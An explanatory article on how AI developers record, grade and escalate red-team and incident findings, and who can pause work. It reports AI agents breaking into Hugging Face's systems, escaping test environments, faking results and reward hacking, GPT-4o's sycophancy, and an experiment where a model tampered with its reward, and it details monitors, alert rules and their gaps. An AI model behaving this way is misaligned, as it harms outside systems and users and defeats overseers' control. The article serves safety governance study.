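# How AI companies escalate internal red-team and incident findings, and when they act on them

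## What counts as a finding, who handles it and what can follow

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay people to look for faults in them. Some test models before release, while others monitor models in use or work out why something went wrong. A finding is a written observation by one of these people that a model, or a safeguard around it, may be unsafe. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as a filter on its answers or a rule that a person must approve its payments.

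The person who makes a finding can rarely do much about it alone. A tester usually cannot postpone a launch, and an engineer on a night shift may not know that a colleague saw the same fault a month ago. So companies rely on escalation, which means passing a finding to someone with more authority or broader knowledge, who must then respond. Posting even an alarming finding in a chat channel is not escalation if nobody has to respond.

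### The basic terms

Suppose a company plans to sell an assistant, built on its newest model, that reads invoices and pays them. Before the launch, a tester forges invoices to see whether the assistant will pay one. This is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses before others do. A colleague runs the assistant through a fixed set of 500 invoices, 40 of them forged, and counts the mistakes. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The assistant pays three of the forgeries, and this result becomes a finding when the colleague records the date, the model version and the three documents.

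Meanwhile the company's own accounts department has started using the assistant. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The assistant approves a forged invoice for £9,000, but a clerk happens to spot it before the bank sends the money. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The assistant then approves another forged invoice, and this time nobody spots it before the money is sent, so the event is an incident. Someone then writes an incident review, or postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it and what will change.

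Red teaming is the better documented of the two kinds of testing. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and a US executive order of 2023 described the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The two methods give a company different findings to escalate. A red teamer tends to report a single striking failure without knowing how common it is, while an evaluation produces a failure rate, such as three in 40, that someone can measure again after a fix.

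People disagree about what counts as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments borrow, requires actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", so the clerk's catch would be a hazard and the lost money an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other definitions and found no agreement. The public AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident, but the European Union's AI Act leaves it out of its definition of a "serious incident". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe. It makes an exception when a model deceives its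 developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Investigators of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) use the word "incident" even more widely. METR, a nonprofit that tests such agents, documented 44 incidents at major developers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments and faked results among them. Both involve an agent crossing a boundary, whatever the damage. This wider sense is useful for following a warning through a company because a crossed boundary is often the first thing anyone sees.

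Older industries have long considered near misses worth collecting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and how the Basel II banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable system in wide use for AI, so the clerk who stopped the £9,000 payment may have no form to fill in and no designated person to tell.

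### Seven steps from observation to repair

To get from a first observation to a repaired product, people have to notice a finding, record it, grade it, route it, decide what to do about it, act on it and check the result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a shorter version of this process and argues that red teaming is only for show without it. In that version, an organisation tracks issues, ranks them by risk, mitigates them and verifies that the fixes cause no new problems.

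Testers, staff who use the model at work, and automated monitors can all notice problems. Monitors are programs that scan a model's inputs, outputs and actions for signs of trouble. They can check far more activity than people can, but they also miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Whoever notices a problem usually also records it, and a hurried record can cause the finding to be dropped at the next step.

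An on-call responder, the engineer whose turn it is to answer alarms at any hour, or a safety team usually grades and routes findings. The responder first checks whether the alarm is real, then assigns a severity level, which determines who must be told and how quickly. Three paid forgeries in 40, nine days before launch, might get the second-highest level and be reported to the head of safety the same afternoon.

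A fault is difficult to route when it belongs to no single team, because each team could reasonably assume that another is handling it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that responding to it can take specialists in security, safety, training and alignment (the work of making models act as their developers intend).

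Decision rights determine who has the authority to take a given step. An on-call responder may be able to halt one test, while executives normally decide on a launch. Between them, a large company may have a safety committee, with members from several departments, that weighs the evidence and gives advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above both and oversees safety and security practices.

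Engineers then carry out the decision, and someone checks the fix, preferably someone who did not write it. For the invoice assistant, a proper check means running the 40 forgeries again, along with the 460 genuine invoices, because an assistant that rejected every invoice would pass a test that used only forgeries. If the company stopped anything, a person with the right authority also has to approve the restart.

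Real cases do not always follow this order. A responder who sees money leaving an account will stop the assistant first and grade the event later. Companies also repeat steps. For example, if they find a second fault during a check, they start the whole process again.

### Training runs and reward hacking

Some findings suggest a problem in how a company made the model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers that software adjusts repeatedly in response to examples during a long computation called a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, from post-training, in which developers refine its abilities and conduct.

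Reinforcement learning is one of the main techniques of post-training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a mathematical proof or working code, the grader can be a program, so the model can practise on enormous numbers of tasks without anyone reading what it did.

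This process can go wrong because it strengthens whatever scored well, and the score only stands in for what the developers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way nobody intended, without doing the task as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the standard example of a game-playing agent that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. An invoice assistant rewarded for the number of bills it closes per hour might learn to mark disputed bills as settled.

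Recent examples are more serious. OpenAI describes an agent that had to rebuild a software library without access to the original. The agent obtained the original anyway and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's staff later reviewed the records and found that this general kind of cheating had increased during the training runs behind the Hugging Face break-in.

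A finding about cheating is hard to grade. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts, so a responder looking at one odd result may see it as ingenuity. If training caused the cheating, blocking that one shortcut won't remove the tendency to cheat, and a run still in progress may be strengthening it. In that case, the people in charge of the run most need to hear about the finding, but they may never have met the tester.

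### What the company can do

The possible actions run, roughly, from mildest to strongest:

1. Log it. The company keeps the record and changes nothing for now. For a rare and harmless fault this is reasonable, and it makes a second sighting easier to recognise.
2. Add a safeguard. Engineers leave the model alone and put something around it, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above £500.
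3. Retrain. Developers change the model itself. After the July incident OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.
4. Limit access. Fewer people may use the model, or the model may use fewer tools and reach fewer systems.
5. Delay a launch. OpenAI was holding back its Astra model in late August 2026 while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
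6. Pause training or testing. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and that August it was still keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tried out smaller ones.
7. Roll back. The company returns users to an earlier version of the model.
8. Withdraw. The company takes the model out of use. In an update on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

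The ranking is rough. Retraining a large model can cost more than delaying it by a week, and a company cannot roll back a product that has no earlier version. Companies also combine these actions, and OpenAI took most of them at once.

### Why unreleased models matter as much as products

Discussions of AI risk have long treated release as the moment of decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still equates a deployment decision with releasing a system. On that view, a finding about an unreleased model can wait, because there is time to fix the fault before anyone encounters it.

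However, the model may already be in use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers models that developers use internally for "privileged tasks": AI research, engineering, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. This narrower definition would exclude the invoice assistant in the accounts department. A fault in a model that does privileged tasks can pass into the company's next model, or into the tests meant to catch it.

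METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit, judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

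Testing a model can harm outsiders even if the model is never released, because testers deliberately switch off some safeguards to see what it can do. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing.

Outsiders are also much less likely to raise the alarm about models a company uses internally. When a public product misbehaves, users and journalists complain, and the company often improves it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use generates no such signals. The law may not fill this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage in that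 breach. A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A company's own escalation process is therefore often the only one that covers these models.

### The decisions nobody publishes

Most decisions of this kind never become public, which limits any conclusion about them. European guidance, for example, does require companies to explain in model reports why they are going ahead with a deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. But that requirement doesn't cover a company that quietly shelves a launch after a warning. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that there is no standard reporting procedure for models in internal use.

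Outside assessors see what companies agree to show them. In the pilot behind its risk report, METR let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and let those that stayed redact or anonymise that information. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The 44 incidents are a minimum count from companies that chose to take part, and nobody can calculate a rate from them.

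The record is incomplete even for the Hugging Face case, which is unusually well documented. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days on OpenAI's premises. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, but by OpenAI's own account an internal team had seen the first signs in late May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out on the day of publication that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

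That case also had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. If the agents had touched only OpenAI's machines, the public might never have heard of it. Successes are just as easy to miss, because journalists have very little to find when a committee heeds a warning and delays a launch by a week. The known cases therefore lean towards failures with outside witnesses, and probably towards problems that companies caught and were happy to publicise. They are decent evidence of how a warning can get lost, but almost no evidence of how often that happens.

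## Recording and grading a finding so that it can be acted on

A warning can be too vague to act on. Suppose the tester of the invoice assistant posts a message that it "seems careless with forged bills". The head of safety can do little with this, because the tester might mean one odd payment or a fault that will cost customers money every day.

### What a usable finding contains

A usable finding covers six things: what the tester saw, how often, under which conditions, how bad the outcome could plausibly be, how sure the tester is, and what decision the tester wants. For the invented assistant it might read:

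> On 2 March the version of the assistant we plan to ship paid 3 of 40 forged invoices. All three named a real supplier but gave a new bank account. A criminal who worked this out could take up to the payment limit of £10,000 each time. I am sure of the count, but I am guessing that the new bank account is the cause. Please decide by Friday whether a person must approve every payment to a new account.

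The total matters as much as the count. Three in 40 is 7.5%, but with so few invoices the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. Even if the assistant had paid none of the 40, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The request at the end is easy to leave out, but without it the recipient can agree with the finding and do nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports a finding in roughly this form. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each. An automated monitor rated 34 of the results (0.063%) at one of the two highest severity levels, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

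OpenAI also reported the test conditions, including some that weaken the result, so readers can judge how far to trust it. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's written reasoning showed suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older model, and such suspicion may make a model behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the second-highest level.

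Sometimes a finding can't be graded because nobody recorded it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when roughly 50,000 people were rating or chatting with Anthropic's models through outside vendors. A setting meant only for internal use switched off logging as well as the blocking of dangerous exchanges, so no worrying exchange reached a reviewer who could grade it.

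### Setting the severity level

Once a finding is recorded, it has to be graded. The monitor in the Astra test graded behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that looks like part of a wider plan against the developer's intentions. OpenAI says that only false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor have triggered level 4.

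This scale grades conduct, so an agent that disables a monitoring system gets a 3 whether or not anything goes wrong while the system is off. That makes the scale well suited to near misses. But a company could also grade the damage done, or the damage that might have followed, and the three methods can give the same incident very different grades.

A finding's severity grade can depend on which facts the grader considers, as in the 2026 cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems. In its severity assessment, Anthropic stressed that the models had kept to the exercise they were given, acted alone and hidden nothing. In some cases they had tried to stop. These facts support a lower grade. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, which supports a higher one. The owner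 of a system that Claude broke into might disregard all of this and grade by the damage.

A company can settle some of this argument in advance. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has been drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each severity level. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run, and correcting it before the next one. With such a list, a responder has to recognise a behaviour, which is easier than predicting its consequences. However, the list won't include new kinds of misbehaviour.

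Grading a finding too low is usually worse than grading it too high, because the mistake is harder to notice. If the grade is too high, people are woken up and useful work stops, and they complain the next morning. If it is too low, the finding waits with someone who lacks the authority to act, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the harm occurs. That's a reason to grade by the worst plausible outcome and lower the level as evidence comes in.

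Still, a company can't do this with every finding. In the Astra test, 13.62% of tasks (about 7,400) were flagged at level 1 or 2, more than 200 for every serious one. If cautious graders had raised 1% of those to level 3, they would have tripled the number of serious flags.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A finding is hardest to grade when it is only an impression. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and more use of feedback from users. One change added a reward during training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been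 limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

Before a launch, OpenAI put each candidate through several kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about things like mathematics, coding and personality.
- Experts spent time talking to it, in what staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
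- In a small A/B test, some users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

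OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Friday 2 May, the company wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

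OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees later gave reporters a somewhat different account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss this problem. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch, and OpenAI's failure was to give their view too little weight.

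OpenAI's rollback only returned users to a version from late March, called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Weighing unease against a good metric

How much should a tester's unease have counted? An invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose that 10% of candidate updates are bad. Testers object to 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. A/B tests look good for 70% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates:

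| | Bad updates | Good updates | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Testers object | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Testers object and the A/B test looks good | 42 | 81 | 34% |

An objection is six times as likely for a bad update as for a good one, so the objection quadruples the chance that this update is bad. The good A/B result lowers that chance only a little, because bad updates get good A/B results nearly as often as good updates do.

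The last row assumes that a bad update is equally likely to do well in the A/B test whether or not testers object to it, and that the same is true of a good update. This is doubtful for sycophancy, because the flattery that puts testers off also pleases users. Suppose that when testers object to a bad update, it still does well in the A/B test 95% of the time. Then the last row contains 57 bad updates and 81 good ones, so the chance that an update is bad is 41%, slightly higher than before the good A/B result.

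The real A/B test was probably weak in this way. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The update's training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on what it had just trained it to get. People also don't reliably mark flattery down. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preference often scored well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. Such an A/B test could still catch a slow or confusing update, because users dislike those.

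The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The example supports him on how to weigh the evidence. It also shows why the decision was hard, because about two in three updates with this mixture of evidence would have been fine. With a 34% chance of a bad launch, a delay is worth it if a bad launch would do more than about three times as much harm as the delay. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, it probably would.

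Instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have waited and measured what worried the testers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quick sycophancy test fails 80% of bad updates and 10% of good ones, and that its errors are independent of the other evidence. If the doubtful update fails, the chance that it is bad rises from 34% to about 81%. If it passes, the chance drops to about 10%, where it started. Testers who suspect a fault but can't prove it can ask for a test like this. One was a realistic option in 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI was already working on its own.

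### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as formal reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

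Outsiders could not check this at first. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update, which OpenAI's account leaves out.

By September 2026, there was some evidence that part of the promise had been kept. In its 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that it used deception tests mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. For Astra, it reported alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, let alone customers. This changed which findings could block a model's use, though these findings are measured results, and OpenAI introduced the requirement after the Hugging Face break-in.

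Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it kept the harder half of its promise, which was to act on testers' impressions when the numbers look good. If it stopped a launch for that reason, the public would probably never find out. The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures on which HH had done so well.

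### Dismissed flags in Anthropic's training environments

People raised doubts about GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements. At Anthropic in 2026, people overruled correct warnings from automated monitors.

The warnings concerned training environments. An environment consists of a practice task for reinforcement learning, the tools the model may use, and the grader that scores the model's work. A grader that is easy to fool, or a task that is impossible without cheating, can lead to reward hacking. Anthropic's automated systems reviewed its environments and flagged suspicious ones, and a person then had to judge each flag.

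Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and that faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. During a freeze on environment changes that April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why, but the workload is a likely cause.

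A reviewer who sees flawed training environments one at a time could reasonably grade each as a minor bug. To test their combined effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

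The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't show how a few that quality control missed would affect an ordinary model. Anthropic says only that its imperfect quality control may have contributed to its incidents that summer. But the result suggests that a company should grade flags of this sort together as well as individually.

### Alert fatigue and the rules for dismissing a flag

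Hospitals have had this problem for years. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and doctors who see too many warnings start to click past them, which is known as alert fatigue. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues reviewed 157,483 such alerts, as reported in HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Staff overrode 82,889 of them, and only about half of those overrides were appropriate, so staff wrongly overrode roughly one alert in four.

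However, a high dismissal rate can result from poor alerts rather than careless reviewers. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where staff overrode more than 90% of alerts. They were mostly right to, since only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. To find out which cause applies, someone has to check a sample of dismissed alerts and count how many were genuine. An AI company could do the same with its flags to learn whether to retrain the monitor or hire more reviewers.

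A company can set stricter requirements for dismissing a flag, since telling reviewers to try harder is unlikely to achieve much when the queue keeps growing. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissal, and it required every repaired environment to pass a fresh review before going back into training. A simple further step would be to make reviewers write down why they dismissed a flag, so that a colleague who sees the same flag a month later can tell whether the reason still holds. For serious flags, a second person could confirm the dismissal.

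OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under the older practice, responders needed a reason to stop, and on 27 June 2026 staff let a test continue after confirming an alert about agents in it.

The new rule will cause some needless pauses, and tired staff may be tempted to call a doubtful flag conclusively false to avoid a pause. The rule also depends on the monitor's grading, because only the most severe alerts are sure to page someone at night. A serious finding that the monitor grades too low may never start the 30-minute clock.

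## Who must be told, how fast, and who can stop the work

A severity level has an effect only if a rule requires someone to act on it. By late 2026 OpenAI had two sets of such rules. The older set covers dangerous capabilities, mostly before a launch, and gives the final decision to the chief executive. The newer set, announced in August 2026, covers agents that misbehave during training and testing, and lets on-call staff stop the work themselves.

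### How OpenAI decides on dangerous capabilities

The older rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a published safety policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. OpenAI uses it to track three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

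The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor anything the invoice assistant could plausibly do comes near that threshold. Whether OpenAI acts on findings like these depends on its ordinary launch reviews, which it changed in 2025.

When a new OpenAI model might reach a threshold, staff run automated evaluations and write up the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts.

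If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

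The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, normally for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee that leadership has rejected the group's advice, so the board's power to overrule depends on leadership reporting the dispute or a committee member asking about it.

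The rest of the process has no deadline either. For a danger that develops quickly, staff can request a "fast track", in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair contacts leadership for an immediate reaction. OpenAI doesn't specify how many hours or days this should take.

The process can still be quick. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level.

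The framework also lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a tester can find out what happened to a finding. Employees can report a suspected breach of the framework through OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports.

In 2025 it was hard to find out who was in charge of the group. OpenAI did not name its members when it published the framework. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also quotes a former employee who said they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

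Critics also objected that the standard was vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because two honest people can read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, in which case the chief executive decides.

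OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of it dates from 2023, before any model had come close to the Critical thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

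### The half-hour rules of August 2026

The Preparedness Framework is built around deployments. It can cover an agent used only inside the company, or a model partway through its development, but a committee that reads reports is no help to an engineer who gets an alarm at three in the morning. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set out faster rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They work like this:

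1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.
3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages staff.
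4. The people paged may end the experiment at once. Otherwise OpenAI expects a pause unless they conclusively clear the alert within 30 minutes.

OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The two half-hours run consecutively, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects its behaviour, and longer if the detectors miss the early signs. The word "expects" is also a little weak, since OpenAI announced no consequence for a team that lets the work continue. Still, the rules are much more definite than a request to act urgently.

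OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools for any purpose. Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, and left some other work with tools unmonitored.

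OpenAI believes the new system would have caught the agents in July and paged its security team more than a day before they entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but it is a retrospective test on a single case and doesn't show how the system would handle behaviour nobody has seen before.

The half-hour rules cover the first hour. For the rest of the response, OpenAI is adding a misalignment protocol to its existing safety-incident plan. The protocol is meant to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, identify which teams must join the response, and establish who may pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders, and approve a restart. Parts of it were still under development when OpenAI described it in its incident report.

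OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, explains how the company will track and disclose cases of misaligned behaviour. Any employee may flag a case to the safety and alignment teams, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outsider or carry out a wider safety review, have no deadline, so the most serious cases may well take the longest to publish.

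The table compares the routes a finding can take at OpenAI.

| Route | Trigger | Who is told | Time limit | Who decides | Who can overrule | What OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch review | Model may reach a High or Critical threshold | Safety Advisory Group | None | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Results and reasons, for major launches |
| Fast track | Risk of severe harm develops rapidly | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | "Urgently" | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Not specified |
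| Top-priority alert | Likely violation of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to alert, 30 to clear it | The teams paged | Not specified | Not specified |
| Misalignment report | An employee flags a case | Safety and alignment teams | 6 or 12 business days to publish; none for complex cases | Investigators | Not specified | A report on each case chosen for disclosure |
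| Breach report | An employee suspects a breach of the framework | Staff who handle raised concerns | None | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The most important gap is in the third row. If a safety engineer pauses a large training run at night and the head of research wants it running again by morning, nothing OpenAI has published settles whose decision stands. The planned protocol should settle this if it does assign the right to approve a restart.

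### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly made the decision on a dangerous capability and informed the board before going ahead. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. OpenAI's framework doesn't require the chief executive to get the agreement of an equivalent officer.

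Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, which one or more of the company's internal governance councils had to review and approve. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than a single officer can, but it is harder to reach outside working hours.

Companies can also weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that wording in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). When OpenAI announced its pause that August, Anthropic said its own commitment to scaling safely had not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a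 pause. That is not very reassuring, because Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during testing.

### Who has to prove what

The most important word in OpenAI's August rules is probably "conclusively", because on-call staff often can't tell within half an hour whether an alert is serious. If work continues by default while they are unsure, anyone who wants to stop it has to show that something is wrong, whereas a default pause puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

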